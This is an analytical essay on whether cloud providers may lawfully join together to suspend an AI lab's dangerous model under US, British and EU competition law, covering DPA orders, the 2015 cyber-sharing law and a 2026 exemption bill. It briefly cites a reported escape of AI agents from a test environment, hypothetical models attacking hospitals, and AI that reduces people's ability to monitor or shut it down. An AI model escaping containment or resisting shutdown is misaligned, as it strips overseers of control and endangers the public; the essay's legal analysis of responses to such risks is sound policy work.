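The White House accord on AI of 29 September 2026 is a more formal kind of encouragement, but it would not protect a joint suspension either. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up these terms as an instruction to "police yourselves". Trump called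 the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether Congress should later turn the steps into law.

Each company can take these steps inside its own business, so the accord creates little antitrust risk by itself. But it does not require anyone to cut off a lab, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The test that the Justice Department applied to FEMA's work with the distributors required both compulsion and supervision, so the accord would fail it. Amazon and Microsoft, both major suppliers to Anthropic, did not sign the accord.

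Trump also said that a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement. If a member called Google and SpaceX and urged both to suspend Anthropic, the call would not make an agreement between them lawful. It might help them show that they had made no agreement, if each had checked its own systems and decided without asking what the other would do. The member's call would do little to help them if they had then called each other to agree on a time for the suspension.

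### An order to stop

A binding order changes the case much more. If the government orders Google and Amazon to stop running a model, each has to obey whatever the other does, and a plaintiff would struggle to describe their obedience as an agreement. If the order comes under the Defense Production Act, Section 707 also protects a company that complies from damages and penalties for the results, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* calls this section a critical part of the system.

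The legal basis for the order might be section 101 of the Act, which lets the President direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In 2020 Trump used it to give the Secretary of Health and Human Services power over the distribution of medical supplies, including in the civilian market. A president might try to allocate scarce AI chips away from a dangerous model in the same way. This would be a novel use, since governments usually allocate scarce goods to ensure that somebody gets them, whereas the aim here would be to keep them from one customer. The legal doubts would worry the providers less because their protection under section 707 would not depend on the order surviving in court.

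A request from an official might be enough for AWS to end service under its public contract, but unlike an order, it would not compel any provider to act. Providers acting under an order would also have to stay within its terms. If it covered one model and they agreed among themselves to close all of the lab's accounts, they would be responsible for the extra suspension.

### Asking the government to act

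Competitors can ask for such an order together, even if they hope to harm a rival. Lawyers call this protection the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases. In the 1961 case, railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. In the 1965 case, a union and large coal companies had lobbied for a minimum wage that small mines would struggle to pay.

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects real attempts to persuade the government, but not shams in which companies use the process itself to harass a competitor and do not care about the result. It also does not cover lobbying a private body in the same way. In *Allied Tube*, steel-pipe makers claimed this protection after packing a fire safety association's meeting, and the Supreme Court refused because the association was not a government. Cloud providers that persuaded an industry group to blacklist a lab could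 expect to be refused too, even if the group included every large cloud company.

In its letter to the medical distributors, the Department of Justice said that protection for petitioning is stronger when the government makes its own policy choice and that choice causes the harm. A suspension order would fit this description if officials had examined the evidence and decided that the model was dangerous. The providers would have weaker protection if they had already agreed to cut off the lab's compute and wanted an official's signature to cover their agreement.

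Providers would probably want to compare evidence before asking for an order, since each can see only part of what a lab is doing. It would be safer for each to send sensitive information to the government separately, as the distributors did, for officials to combine. That would take time, and officials might not know what to look for. Congress has made a limited antitrust exception that lets companies share information about cyber threats directly with each other.

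## The cybersecurity exemption and the 2026 bill that would extend it to AI

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets Amazon warn Google that a lab's AI model is breaking into computers, and explain how to recognise the attack, without violating antitrust law. The Act does not protect an agreement between the two companies to cut the lab off. A bill introduced in July 2026, which Congress has not passed, would exempt some agreements to limit AI. Its wording seems to cover a joint suspension by compute providers, although its supporters have mainly discussed cooperation between labs.

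### What the 2015 Act lets companies share

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies would not share information about cyberattacks with competitors, because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop legitimate sharing. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, companies still had enough doubts that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

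The Act protects private companies that exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the network address it comes from or the software flaw it exploits. It also protects them when they exchange defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks the attack, or help each other investigate or stop it. The exemption applies only if their purpose is to protect computer systems or the information on them. It covers federal antitrust law and state antitrust laws consistent with it, so it is also a defense to private suits for treble damages.

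The Act does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing or boycotting. It also does not permit competitors to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

Suppose Amazon notices that a lab's model running on Amazon's machines is attacking hospitals. It could send Google samples of the attack code, and Google could search its own data centres for the same code and close the lab's account if it found any. This would help because each provider sees only part of what a lab is doing. But if the two companies agreed to close the lab's accounts at six o'clock, the Act would not protect that agreement, and a court would judge it under the ordinary rules on group boycotts.

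The Act is much less useful if the danger is not a cyberattack. For example, a provider that fears a partly trained model will help someone make a biological virus has no cyberattack to report. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already lets labs share relevant research, but he would prefer that Congress expressly exempt such sharing.

### A law that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act is in force until 11 December 2026. Congress gave it ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The stopgap funding law of September then moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December, as Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*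 (2026) reported.

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). By early November, the standoff had lasted more than a year (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

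If the Act lapses, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but not new warnings. Amazon's lawyers might approve a message to Google on Friday 11 December and reject the same message the next morning. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the short renewals make it hard for companies to plan how they will share information.

### The research law of 1984

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a law on joint research, and Congress later extended it to joint production. It reduces the antitrust risk of working with a competitor but does not remove it. A court must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason. If the partners have notified the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss instead of triple that amount, so a group that caused a $5 billion loss would owe $5 billion,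 not $15 billion.

Compute providers could probably use this law to set up a joint laboratory for testing models, since it covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. They could not use it for a joint suspension because it excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead points out. Just Security adds that the law suits formal projects better than urgent calls between researchers who have just found a problem.

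Felstead suggests amending the 1984 law to let companies restrict output when they can show that the restriction is linked to reducing a risk. These restrictions would apply only after specific triggers, such as the discovery of a dangerous new ability, and the process would be transparent, time-limited and open to review. The July 2026 bill instead follows the 2015 Act and would exempt the conduct it covers from antitrust law altogether.

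### The risks the July bill covers

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914. The sponsors presented it mainly as a response to distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of someone else's model. According to a document from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

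The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers far more than distillation. It applies where AI has the potential to do at least one of these things:

- Fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, through theft, distillation or their own development, in a way that significantly threatens US national security.
- Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
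- Disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough that a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety is reasonably likely.
- Substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, contain, disable or terminate it, if they have the authority or responsibility to do so.
- Improve itself or other AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- Be open to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of those harms, or that benefits one of the four countries.

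The July escape of OpenAI agents from their test environment would fit the bill's item on loss of control. Providers could also act before an escape, because the bill requires only the potential for harm. It would therefore cover a training run that could produce a model able to help with biological weapons. Under current law, providers would struggle to justify stopping that run.

However, a model is not out of control just because its developer refuses to turn it off. If Anthropic could stop a model and chose not to, the model would not have reduced anyone's ability to disable it. Providers that still wanted to stop it would have to rely on another item, such as weapons or infrastructure.

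### Does the bill cover a joint suspension?

The bill has separate rules for sharing information and for agreeing to limit AI. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk without first telling the government. Like the 2015 Act, the bill's sharing rules would not permit boycotts, but their list of forbidden conduct is shorter and does not include sharing customer lists or future competitive plans. That change would matter to providers because they can hardly discuss a dangerous model without identifying the company it belongs to.

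Companies could also agree to reduce a covered risk by delaying or limiting the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. This is the part of the bill that might protect a joint suspension. It applies to "non-Federal entities", a term the bill takes from the 2015 Act, where it includes private companies, so Amazon and Google clearly qualify. If they turned off a lab's machines, they would be limiting the use or training of its models, and the wording doesn't restrict companies to limiting their own AI.

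The ban on boycotts applies to sharing information, but the sponsors did not repeat it for agreements to limit AI. The providers' lawyers would argue that Congress must have left it out on purpose. An agreement to limit AI will often mean refusing to supply somebody, so a ban on boycotts could defeat much of the exemption.

The lab's lawyers could point out that courts generally read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and a judge might hesitate to treat Congress's silence as permission for a boycott. Senator Schiff's office also lists boycotts among the things that "stay illegal", without distinguishing between the two kinds of cooperation. The examples in Just Security all concern companies that limit their own models, such as labs that agree to release a new model only to trusted partners at first, or to give the government more than 30 days to test it.

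The providers have the better argument from the text, since a court normally follows a statute's words over a senator's summary. But the first providers to rely on it would take a large risk. Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence that either allows suppliers to cut off a customer's AI or limits the exemption to companies that restrict their own AI.

### Telling the Justice Department first

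Before carrying out an agreed limit, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the planned restriction. They would not need the Department's approval or have to wait for a reply, so they could turn off the machines immediately after sending the notice.

The bill makes no exception for emergencies. Even if a model is attacking hospitals, someone has to write the notice before the providers carry out their plan. The providers could prepare most of the text in advance and add the model's name and the evidence when the emergency happens. A general notice filed months earlier would be riskier, because a court might decide that it did not describe a specific risk.

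Each provider could still suspend the lab on its own while the notice was being drafted, since an independent decision needs no exemption. Suppose Amazon turns off the model at 3:00 and sends Google a technical warning. The two then agree to keep every copy offline for three days, and they send the notice before acting on that agreement. The lab would look for evidence that the 3:00 suspension was part of a joint plan, so Amazon would need a record of its own reasons for suspending the model.

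The providers would also have to limit the restriction to what the notice described. If the notice described one model and they closed all of the lab's accounts, the exemption might not cover the additional closures. They could send another notice before widening the restriction.

The Department would have to withhold the notice from the public, and the lab would have no right to see it before losing its machines. The bill also allows the notice to be used only in cases where the government seeks an injunction. Read literally, this could stop Amazon from showing its notice to a judge if the lab sued, even though Amazon would have to prove that it qualified for the exemption. The sponsors probably meant only to restrict what the government does with the information.

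### Proving a single purpose

Companies that wanted the exemption would have to prove it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. The purpose could still count as exclusive if an "insubstantial part" of the action served another purpose, but the bill doesn't say how much is insubstantial.

A specialist cloud with no models of its own would find this easier than Google, which might gain customers for Gemini. Gaining customers would not by itself make that Google's purpose, but Google could lose the exemption over a single message about timing the suspension for a Gemini launch.

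Under the July bill, the providers would have to prove their own good intentions, and no official would have approved their plan. That is a heavier burden for them than under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, where the lab has to prove that the providers meant to violate antitrust law.

A provider that received information from a competitor would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it. If Amazon told Google how much computing power a dangerous model was using, Google's security engineers could use the figure to find other copies of the model, but they should not pass it to the people planning the next version of Gemini.

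Because of these safeguards, the exemption might not end a lawsuit quickly. A judge can rarely decide what people intended before both sides have exchanged documents, so the lab could probably obtain the providers' internal messages. The exemption would give the providers a defence they lack today, but they might spend years proving it.

### What a suspended lab could still do

The July bill covers only antitrust law, so a lab could still sue its providers for breach of contract. Section 708 has a defence to such claims, but the bill does not. Amazon could therefore prove that its agreement with Google was exempt and still lose a suit by Anthropic if their contract gave Amazon no right to suspend service. Any cap on damages in that contract could greatly reduce the amount Amazon owed.

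The bill would still allow antitrust suits over conduct outside the exemption. For example, a lab could concede that the providers were right to stop its model for the first three days but sue over the next three weeks, arguing that by then the danger had passed and the providers were protecting their own sales. The bill sets no time limit on a restriction and does not require a hearing or an appeal.

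The Attorney General could ask a court for an order stopping an agreement that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block the order if the companies failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, if hospitals were using a lab's model to find flaws in their software, suspending it could leave them more exposed. Only the Attorney General could make this second argument, so the lab would have to persuade the Justice Department to make it.

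### Latta's earlier version

Five weeks before the bill appeared, Latta proposed a similar exemption as an amendment to a larger bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have let companies exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delaying or limiting AI. Labs could have used it to discuss a pause, but it did not mention entering into agreements, so it is less clear whether it would have protected the pause itself. Compute providers considering a suspension would have faced the same uncertainty.

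Latta's version would also have given officials more power over the exemption. Companies would have had to notify both the Attorney General and the FTC, and would have had no immunity if either decided that they were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The text did not require a court to agree. A provider could have followed every step and still lost its protection because one of them considered the suspension unreasonably anticompetitive.

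The amendment was broader than the Senate bill in some respects. It counted harm to "national economic security" when AI disrupted critical infrastructure, which the Senate bill does not. It also required only a "reasonable" risk of harm from AI that improves itself, while the Senate bill requires a "substantial" one.

| Measure | What companies could do together | Notice to the government | Protection |
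|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | Share cyber threat information and help each other against attacks | None | Exempt from antitrust law |
| 1984 Act, as amended | Carry out joint research or production | Needed for the limit on damages | Rule of reason; actual damages only |
| Latta amendment, June 2026 | Share information on AI risks and coordinate strategies for delays | Before a delay, to the Attorney General and the FTC | Exempt if the companies prove their purpose and neither recipient objects |
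| Schiff-Banks bill, July 2026 | Share information on AI risks and agree to delay or limit AI | Before a delay or limit, to the Justice Department | Exempt if the companies prove their purpose |

### The defence bill and the administration's reply

Supporters tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. The headline says only that they sought it, so the exemption was apparently no longer in the bill by then. In November, business groups were still trying to add a renewal of the 2015 Act to the defence bill, and the AI exemption could in principle return the same way.

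AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for building protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

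Officials have been friendlier to sharing information about distillation. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. The same month, Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The head of that division would receive the notices if the July bill became law.

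Congress therefore seems more likely to let companies share information than to let them limit AI. If it allowed only information sharing, compute providers could compare evidence about a dangerous model but would still have to decide separately whether to suspend it.

### Are companies really afraid to cooperate?

Supporters of the bill argue that antitrust fears stop companies from doing useful safety work. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He said the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He also said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

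This evidence comes from people with an interest in the result. Meserole represents companies that the exemption would protect. The article discloses that its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, wrote an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. It also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may discourage cooperation, and an exemption would not remove either.

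Still, the companies' caution is believable. The labs have cooperated a little. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead notes that these tests focused on models that were already public, possibly because the labs feared that regulators would object to sharing unreleased ones. Researchers will probably call competitors less often if they have to ask a lawyer each time.

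The case for exempting a joint suspension differs from the case for exempting the sharing of AI test results. According to Just Security, the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what companies could lawfully do, but it gave them far more certainty. An exemption for sharing test results might do the same. A joint suspension could easily be an illegal boycott today, so exempting it would change the law, not just make it more certain. Supporters would need to show that separate suspensions are too slow or would let a dangerous model be moved to another provider.

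### Would an exemption protect collusion?

Critics think the companies mainly want to escape competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Google's support for the July bill will not reassure anyone who shares their suspicion, because Google sells both models and computing power. The bill's other supporters include the advocacy group Encode AI and an organisation that shares security information among health companies.

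Just Security replies that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, since companies would have to notify the Justice Department and prove good faith, and would have no protection for anything beyond the covered risks. These conditions would probably deter an ordinary price-fixing cartel, because few executives would want to describe a fake danger to the department in writing and then defend it in court.

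But the safeguards mostly concern companies' motives rather than the harm to competition. Suppose several labs sincerely agree to delay their next models by a year to reduce a small risk. Under the rule of reason, a judge could consider how much the delay would harm customers. Under the bill, the labs could be exempt however great that harm was, and the Attorney General could not defeat the exemption on that ground. Providers could also suspend a whole lab when stopping one model would have been enough, if they could prove that their only purpose was to reduce the risk. A judge might treat the broader suspension as evidence of another motive, but the bill does not require companies to choose the least harmful restriction.

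Felstead argues for protecting safety cooperation through a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent it from covering ordinary collusion. He opposes a "general dispensation" for AI labs. A time limit and a rule against restricting more than necessary would be obvious additions to the July bill, especially if it would let suppliers shut down a customer.

### Guidance, regulation or both

Most specialists on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel opposed an exemption. One argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance when technology changes, while Congress might leave an outdated exemption in place. The same specialist warned that if safety can excuse harm to competition, other social goals will soon be used to excuse it too. Another doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption, but also wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies.

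Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks AI companies have more room to cooperate under existing law than the argument about a waiver suggests. That may well be true of joint tests and warnings. Just Security wants the agencies to issue guidance while Congress works on the bill. Guidance would not be enough for a joint suspension, because the suspended lab could still sue.

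One panelist preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not protect the public on their own. Such a law could let an official order each compute provider to shut down a model. Felstead, who favours a statutory duty on developers, thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term.

Companies can consistently ask for both regulation and an exemption, though Ferguson's suspicion of those that do is understandable. They might need permission to coordinate until a regulator has the power to halt a dangerous model. The exemption in the July bill has no expiry date, so it would continue even after a regulator gained that power. Congress could amend the bill to end the exemption at that point.

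## European and British law: the emergency orders of 2020 and the ordinary rules

Even with complete immunity from US antitrust law, Google and Amazon could face fines and lawsuits in the European Union and Britain for jointly suspending a lab, because both have their own rules against agreements between competitors. A British minister can lift the British rules within a day. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can do much less, and a joint suspension would probably break the ordinary EU rules.

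### Britain: an order signed at lunchtime

In March 2020 British shoppers were emptying supermarket shelves faster than staff could refill them. The supermarkets wanted to agree on rationing and deliveries, but the Competition Act 1998 forbids agreements that restrict competition. The Act also lets a minister exclude agreements from that ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy".

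Paul Scully, a junior business minister, signed *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* (2020) at 1 pm on 27 March. The government put it before Parliament 90 minutes later, and it took effect the next day. It also covered agreements companies had made since 1 March.

Supermarkets and their suppliers could now agree on how much each shopper could buy, share staff, tell each other what they had in stock, and coordinate opening hours. They still could not exchange information about costs or prices. They did not need approval, but within 14 days of making an agreement they had to tell the government who had made it, when, and what it covered. The government had to publish a register of these agreements.

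Under a British order like those of 2020, compute providers could switch off a model at night and write to the minister the following week, whereas the July 2026 bill in Congress would require companies to send a notice before they act.

The minister had to end the arrangement, with at least 28 days' notice, once the threat to food supplies had passed. The government revoked the groceries order on 8 October 2020 with a later order, the *Amendment and Revocation Order 2020*. According to TSO's catalogue entry, it also corrected defects in the earlier orders, which officials had written in a great hurry.

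*The Competition Act 1998 (Dairy Produce) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, which a minister signed on 30 April 2020, is a closer precedent for a joint suspension. Cafés and restaurants had closed, leaving farmers with milk they could not sell, so the order let dairy businesses cooperate to reduce production temporarily. A minister can therefore use this power to permit a cut in output. But as with the American plan for unsellable pigs, the dairies were not refusing a willing buyer.

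A minister could probably write a similar order for AI models that attack critical infrastructure. The order would remove the competition-law ban itself, so the lab could not win damages in a British court for a breach of that ban. The lab could still sue for breach of contract or ask a judge to review the minister's decision. Backdating the order would help providers that had already acted, but they would have acted without knowing whether the minister would agree to it.

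### Brussels: a letter to the medicine makers

The Commission acted 12 days after Britain, and more cautiously. On 8 April 2020 it published a temporary framework for companies that needed to cooperate to supply scarce essentials, as WilmerHale's *COVID-19* explains. Companies could write to a special mailbox, and the Commission could, at its discretion, send a "comfort letter" about a specific project. It had already been advising companies orally for some weeks, according to Covington's *European Commission publishes exceptional antitrust guidance for undertakings* (2020).

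The Commission sent the first letter the same day to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers. Hospitals were short of medicines for coronavirus patients, and the manufacturers wanted to coordinate so that they did not all make the same drug while another ran out. Morgan Lewis' *COVID-19* calls it the Commission's first comfort letter in almost 20 years.

The manufacturers got an answer about as quickly as the British supermarkets did, but much weaker protection. The British order changed the law, while the Commission's letter, like the US Justice Department's, was only an opinion, which did not bind national courts or stop anyone from suing.

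The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so companies must now judge for themselves whether their agreements are lawful. Constantin writes that Europe therefore has no waiver to grant. This is nearly right, but the Commission can still declare on its own initiative that an agreement does not break the rules, a power it did not use even in the pandemic. It can also write informal guidance letters on new questions, as it did in July 2025 for port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together.

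EU law makes an exception for farming by letting the Commission suspend the ban on restrictive agreements when a farm market is in severe trouble. In spring 2020, the Commission allowed milk producers to plan their output together for up to six months. EU legislators could create a similar power for AI emergencies but have not done so.

### Three banks that closed a customer's accounts

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. Lawyers call an agreement a restriction "by object" when it is so harmful by nature that an authority need not prove its effects. The category resembles the American per se rule, except that companies can still try to justify such an agreement under Article 101(3).

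A Slovak case is the closest European counterpart to *Silver*. Three large banks agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech currency-exchange company that competed with them for customers. Akcenta needed bank accounts to move money in and out of Slovakia. The Slovak competition authority fined the banks in 2009. One of them argued that Akcenta had been operating without the required licence.

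In *Slovenská sporiteľňa* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that the banks' agreement to drive out Akcenta restricted competition by object, even though Akcenta had no licence. Public authorities were responsible for enforcing the licensing rules, and the banks should have complained to them instead of acting themselves.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be in a similar position if they agreed to close a lab's accounts, since they sell something the lab needs and compete with it. As in the American dentists' case, proof that the other side broke the law would not be enough to justify the agreement. The providers could argue that the banks had plenty of time to complain, whereas a model attacking hospitals would do harm before an official could act. The Court also looks at an agreement's aims and context before it finds a restriction by object, so a three-day halt to one workload might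 not count as one. The authority would then have to prove that the halt had harmed competition.

A court would still ask why the providers had not gone to a regulator such as the European Commission. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what Amodei proposed became law in the EU in August 2025. Since August 2026, the same law, the AI Act, has allowed the Commission to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order would go to the lab, not to its compute providers, and the procedure is not designed to produce one overnight. But if a training run might become dangerous in six months, the providers would have trouble explaining why they had not asked the Commission to act.

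### Public-interest rules, from lawyers to football

For about 20 years, European companies had another possible defence. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, since some clients would have liked to hire both from one firm. The Court of Justice upheld it anyway, because the bar could reasonably think the rule was necessary to keep lawyers independent and loyal to their clients. In 2006, the Court applied similar reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport.

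This went further than *Professional Engineers*, in which the US Supreme Court rejected a profession's similar argument. Compute providers could have argued that a rule against running dangerous models also served the public and went no further than necessary.

The Court narrowed the *Wouters* defence in its *European Superleague* judgment of December 2023. Twelve football clubs had announced a new competition in 2021, and the governing bodies FIFA and UEFA threatened to ban the clubs and their players from existing ones. Both bodies organise competitions, and their rules let them decide whether rivals could start one. The Court found that these rules restricted competition by object, because they contained no clear and fair criteria for the decision. It also held that the defence is never available for a restriction by object, which can be justified only under Article 101(3).

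Google and Amazon would be in a position rather like FIFA's if they sold AI models and also decided together which other models could run. Published tests, an independent decision-maker and a chance for the lab to reply would make their rules easier to defend. *Wouters* may not protect ordinary companies at all, since the main cases involved professional and sports bodies that write rules for their members.

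### When the people at risk are not customers

Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement if the companies prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The agreement contains no restriction that is not indispensable.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

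The first condition is more favorable to safety justifications than the American rule of reason, because a safer or better product can count as a benefit in itself. The second is harder to meet, because the consumers are the lab that rents the machines and the people and businesses that use its models, but the suspension might mainly benefit people who use neither the machines nor the models.

The Commission has dealt with a similar problem in environmental cases. In 1999 it approved an agreement in which washing-machine makers that together held nearly the whole European market promised to stop making or importing their least efficient models. Buyers would pay more for a machine but save on electricity. The Commission also counted the benefit of cleaner air for everyone, and estimated that society would gain more than seven times the extra amount buyers paid.

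The Commission allowed the agreement even though it deliberately took products off the market. But the manufacturers gave up their own products and kept competing with each other, whereas compute providers would be taking away another company's products.

Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society count only if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the market. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so that benefit counts. Shoppers in Europe who buy sustainably grown cotton probably do not live near the cotton fields, so the cleaner water there probably does not count.

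On this test, a hospital in Munich that uses the providers' cloud services counts as a consumer that gains when they stop an attack, but a hospital abroad that buys nothing from them may not. The providers' case becomes easier to make as the danger grows, because a worldwide catastrophe would hurt nearly all of their customers too. They would still need good evidence that the danger was real, and the gain to consumers in the market would have to make up for what the lab's users lost.

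The other two conditions make a broad suspension hard to justify. The providers would have to show that neither separate decisions nor a narrower halt would have worked. They would also have to preserve enough competition, which is easier if they stop one workload for three days than if they close all of a lab's accounts.

The guidelines' list of sustainability aims does not include AI safety, but it is open-ended and includes "resilient infrastructure". The guidelines offer a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards that companies write together. Among other conditions, nobody may be forced to join, and the standard must either avoid a significant rise in price or fall in quality, or involve companies that together hold no more than 20 percent of the market. Providers could model a voluntary standard for monitoring dangerous workloads on these conditions, but a joint suspension would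 not fit them, because it works only if nearly every possible supplier takes part.

Britain goes further for climate change agreements. Since October 2023 its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has been willing to count their benefits to all British consumers, whether or not they buy the product. Similar guidance on AI would largely solve the providers' problem of counting benefits to people who are not their customers, at least for people in Britain.

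### A single dominant provider

Article 102 forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, even when it acts alone. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said the rival would have to grant access only if refusing would probably eliminate all competition from the small newspaper, the refusal had no objective justification, and the network had no real substitute. Newspapers could also reach readers through shops and the post, so the publisher lost.

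A multi-cloud lab would struggle to show that one provider was indispensable, as the strict *Bronner* test requires, but it might not have to. In 2025 the Court held that the test does not apply to a platform that a dominant company built for outsiders to use, in that case Google's Android Auto software for cars. Data centres built to rent out seem to fit that description.

The Court added that a threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal, which would help a provider whose own network was under attack. A refusal meant to protect the wider world would be harder to justify because of a 1991 ruling against Hilti, a maker of nail guns. Hilti had tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. The court said that a dominant company should take such concerns to the authorities rather than remove the products itself.

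Proving dominance may be the lab's biggest obstacle. In 2025 the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and European authorities seldom treat a company with less than 40 percent of a market as dominant.

### What European officials said in 2026

AI companies took their case for coordination to Europe before Amodei published his essay. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2 September 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured industry-led safety standards to avoid a "race to the bottom". Leading companies also wanted more coordination on the pace of development.

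Two weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told EU lawmakers that she would invite the main labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, sounded less enthusiastic in remarks covered by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. She apparently made them the next day in New York at the Fordham Competition Law Institute's *53rd Annual Conference on International Antitrust Law and Policy*, whose programme lists her as a speaker. Law360 adds that a senior American official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

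Von der Leyen's support would not protect anyone in court. A speech gives companies even less legal protection than a comfort letter, and hers was about labs slowing themselves down, not suppliers cutting off a lab. If Ribera thinks competition makes AI safer, her department may be reluctant to issue a comfort letter approving a joint suspension.

The CMA has given labs and compute providers little guidance on how far they may coordinate on safety. *AI and collusion* (CMA, 2026), a post from March, concerns software that could help companies fix prices. The CMA's November statement on Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, concerns consumer protection (CMA, 2026).

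### Why American cover stops at the border

Suppose a lab's model runs in Virginia, Dublin and London, and its providers shut down all three sites through an agreement approved under the US Defense Production Act. The agreement would give them a defence in American courts. But they would have carried out part of the suspension in Ireland and part in Britain, so EU and British competition law would also apply. EU law could apply even if every machine were in Virginia, because it covers agreements made abroad if they have foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. Thousands of European businesses losing the same AI model overnight would probably be enough.

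The Court of Justice has already rejected an argument based on an American exemption. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), foreign producers had allegedly coordinated the prices they charged European paper makers. Some American producers belonged to an export association that a US statute exempted from antitrust law, and they argued that the Commission should respect that exemption. The Court answered that the statute allowed export cartels but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both US and European law.

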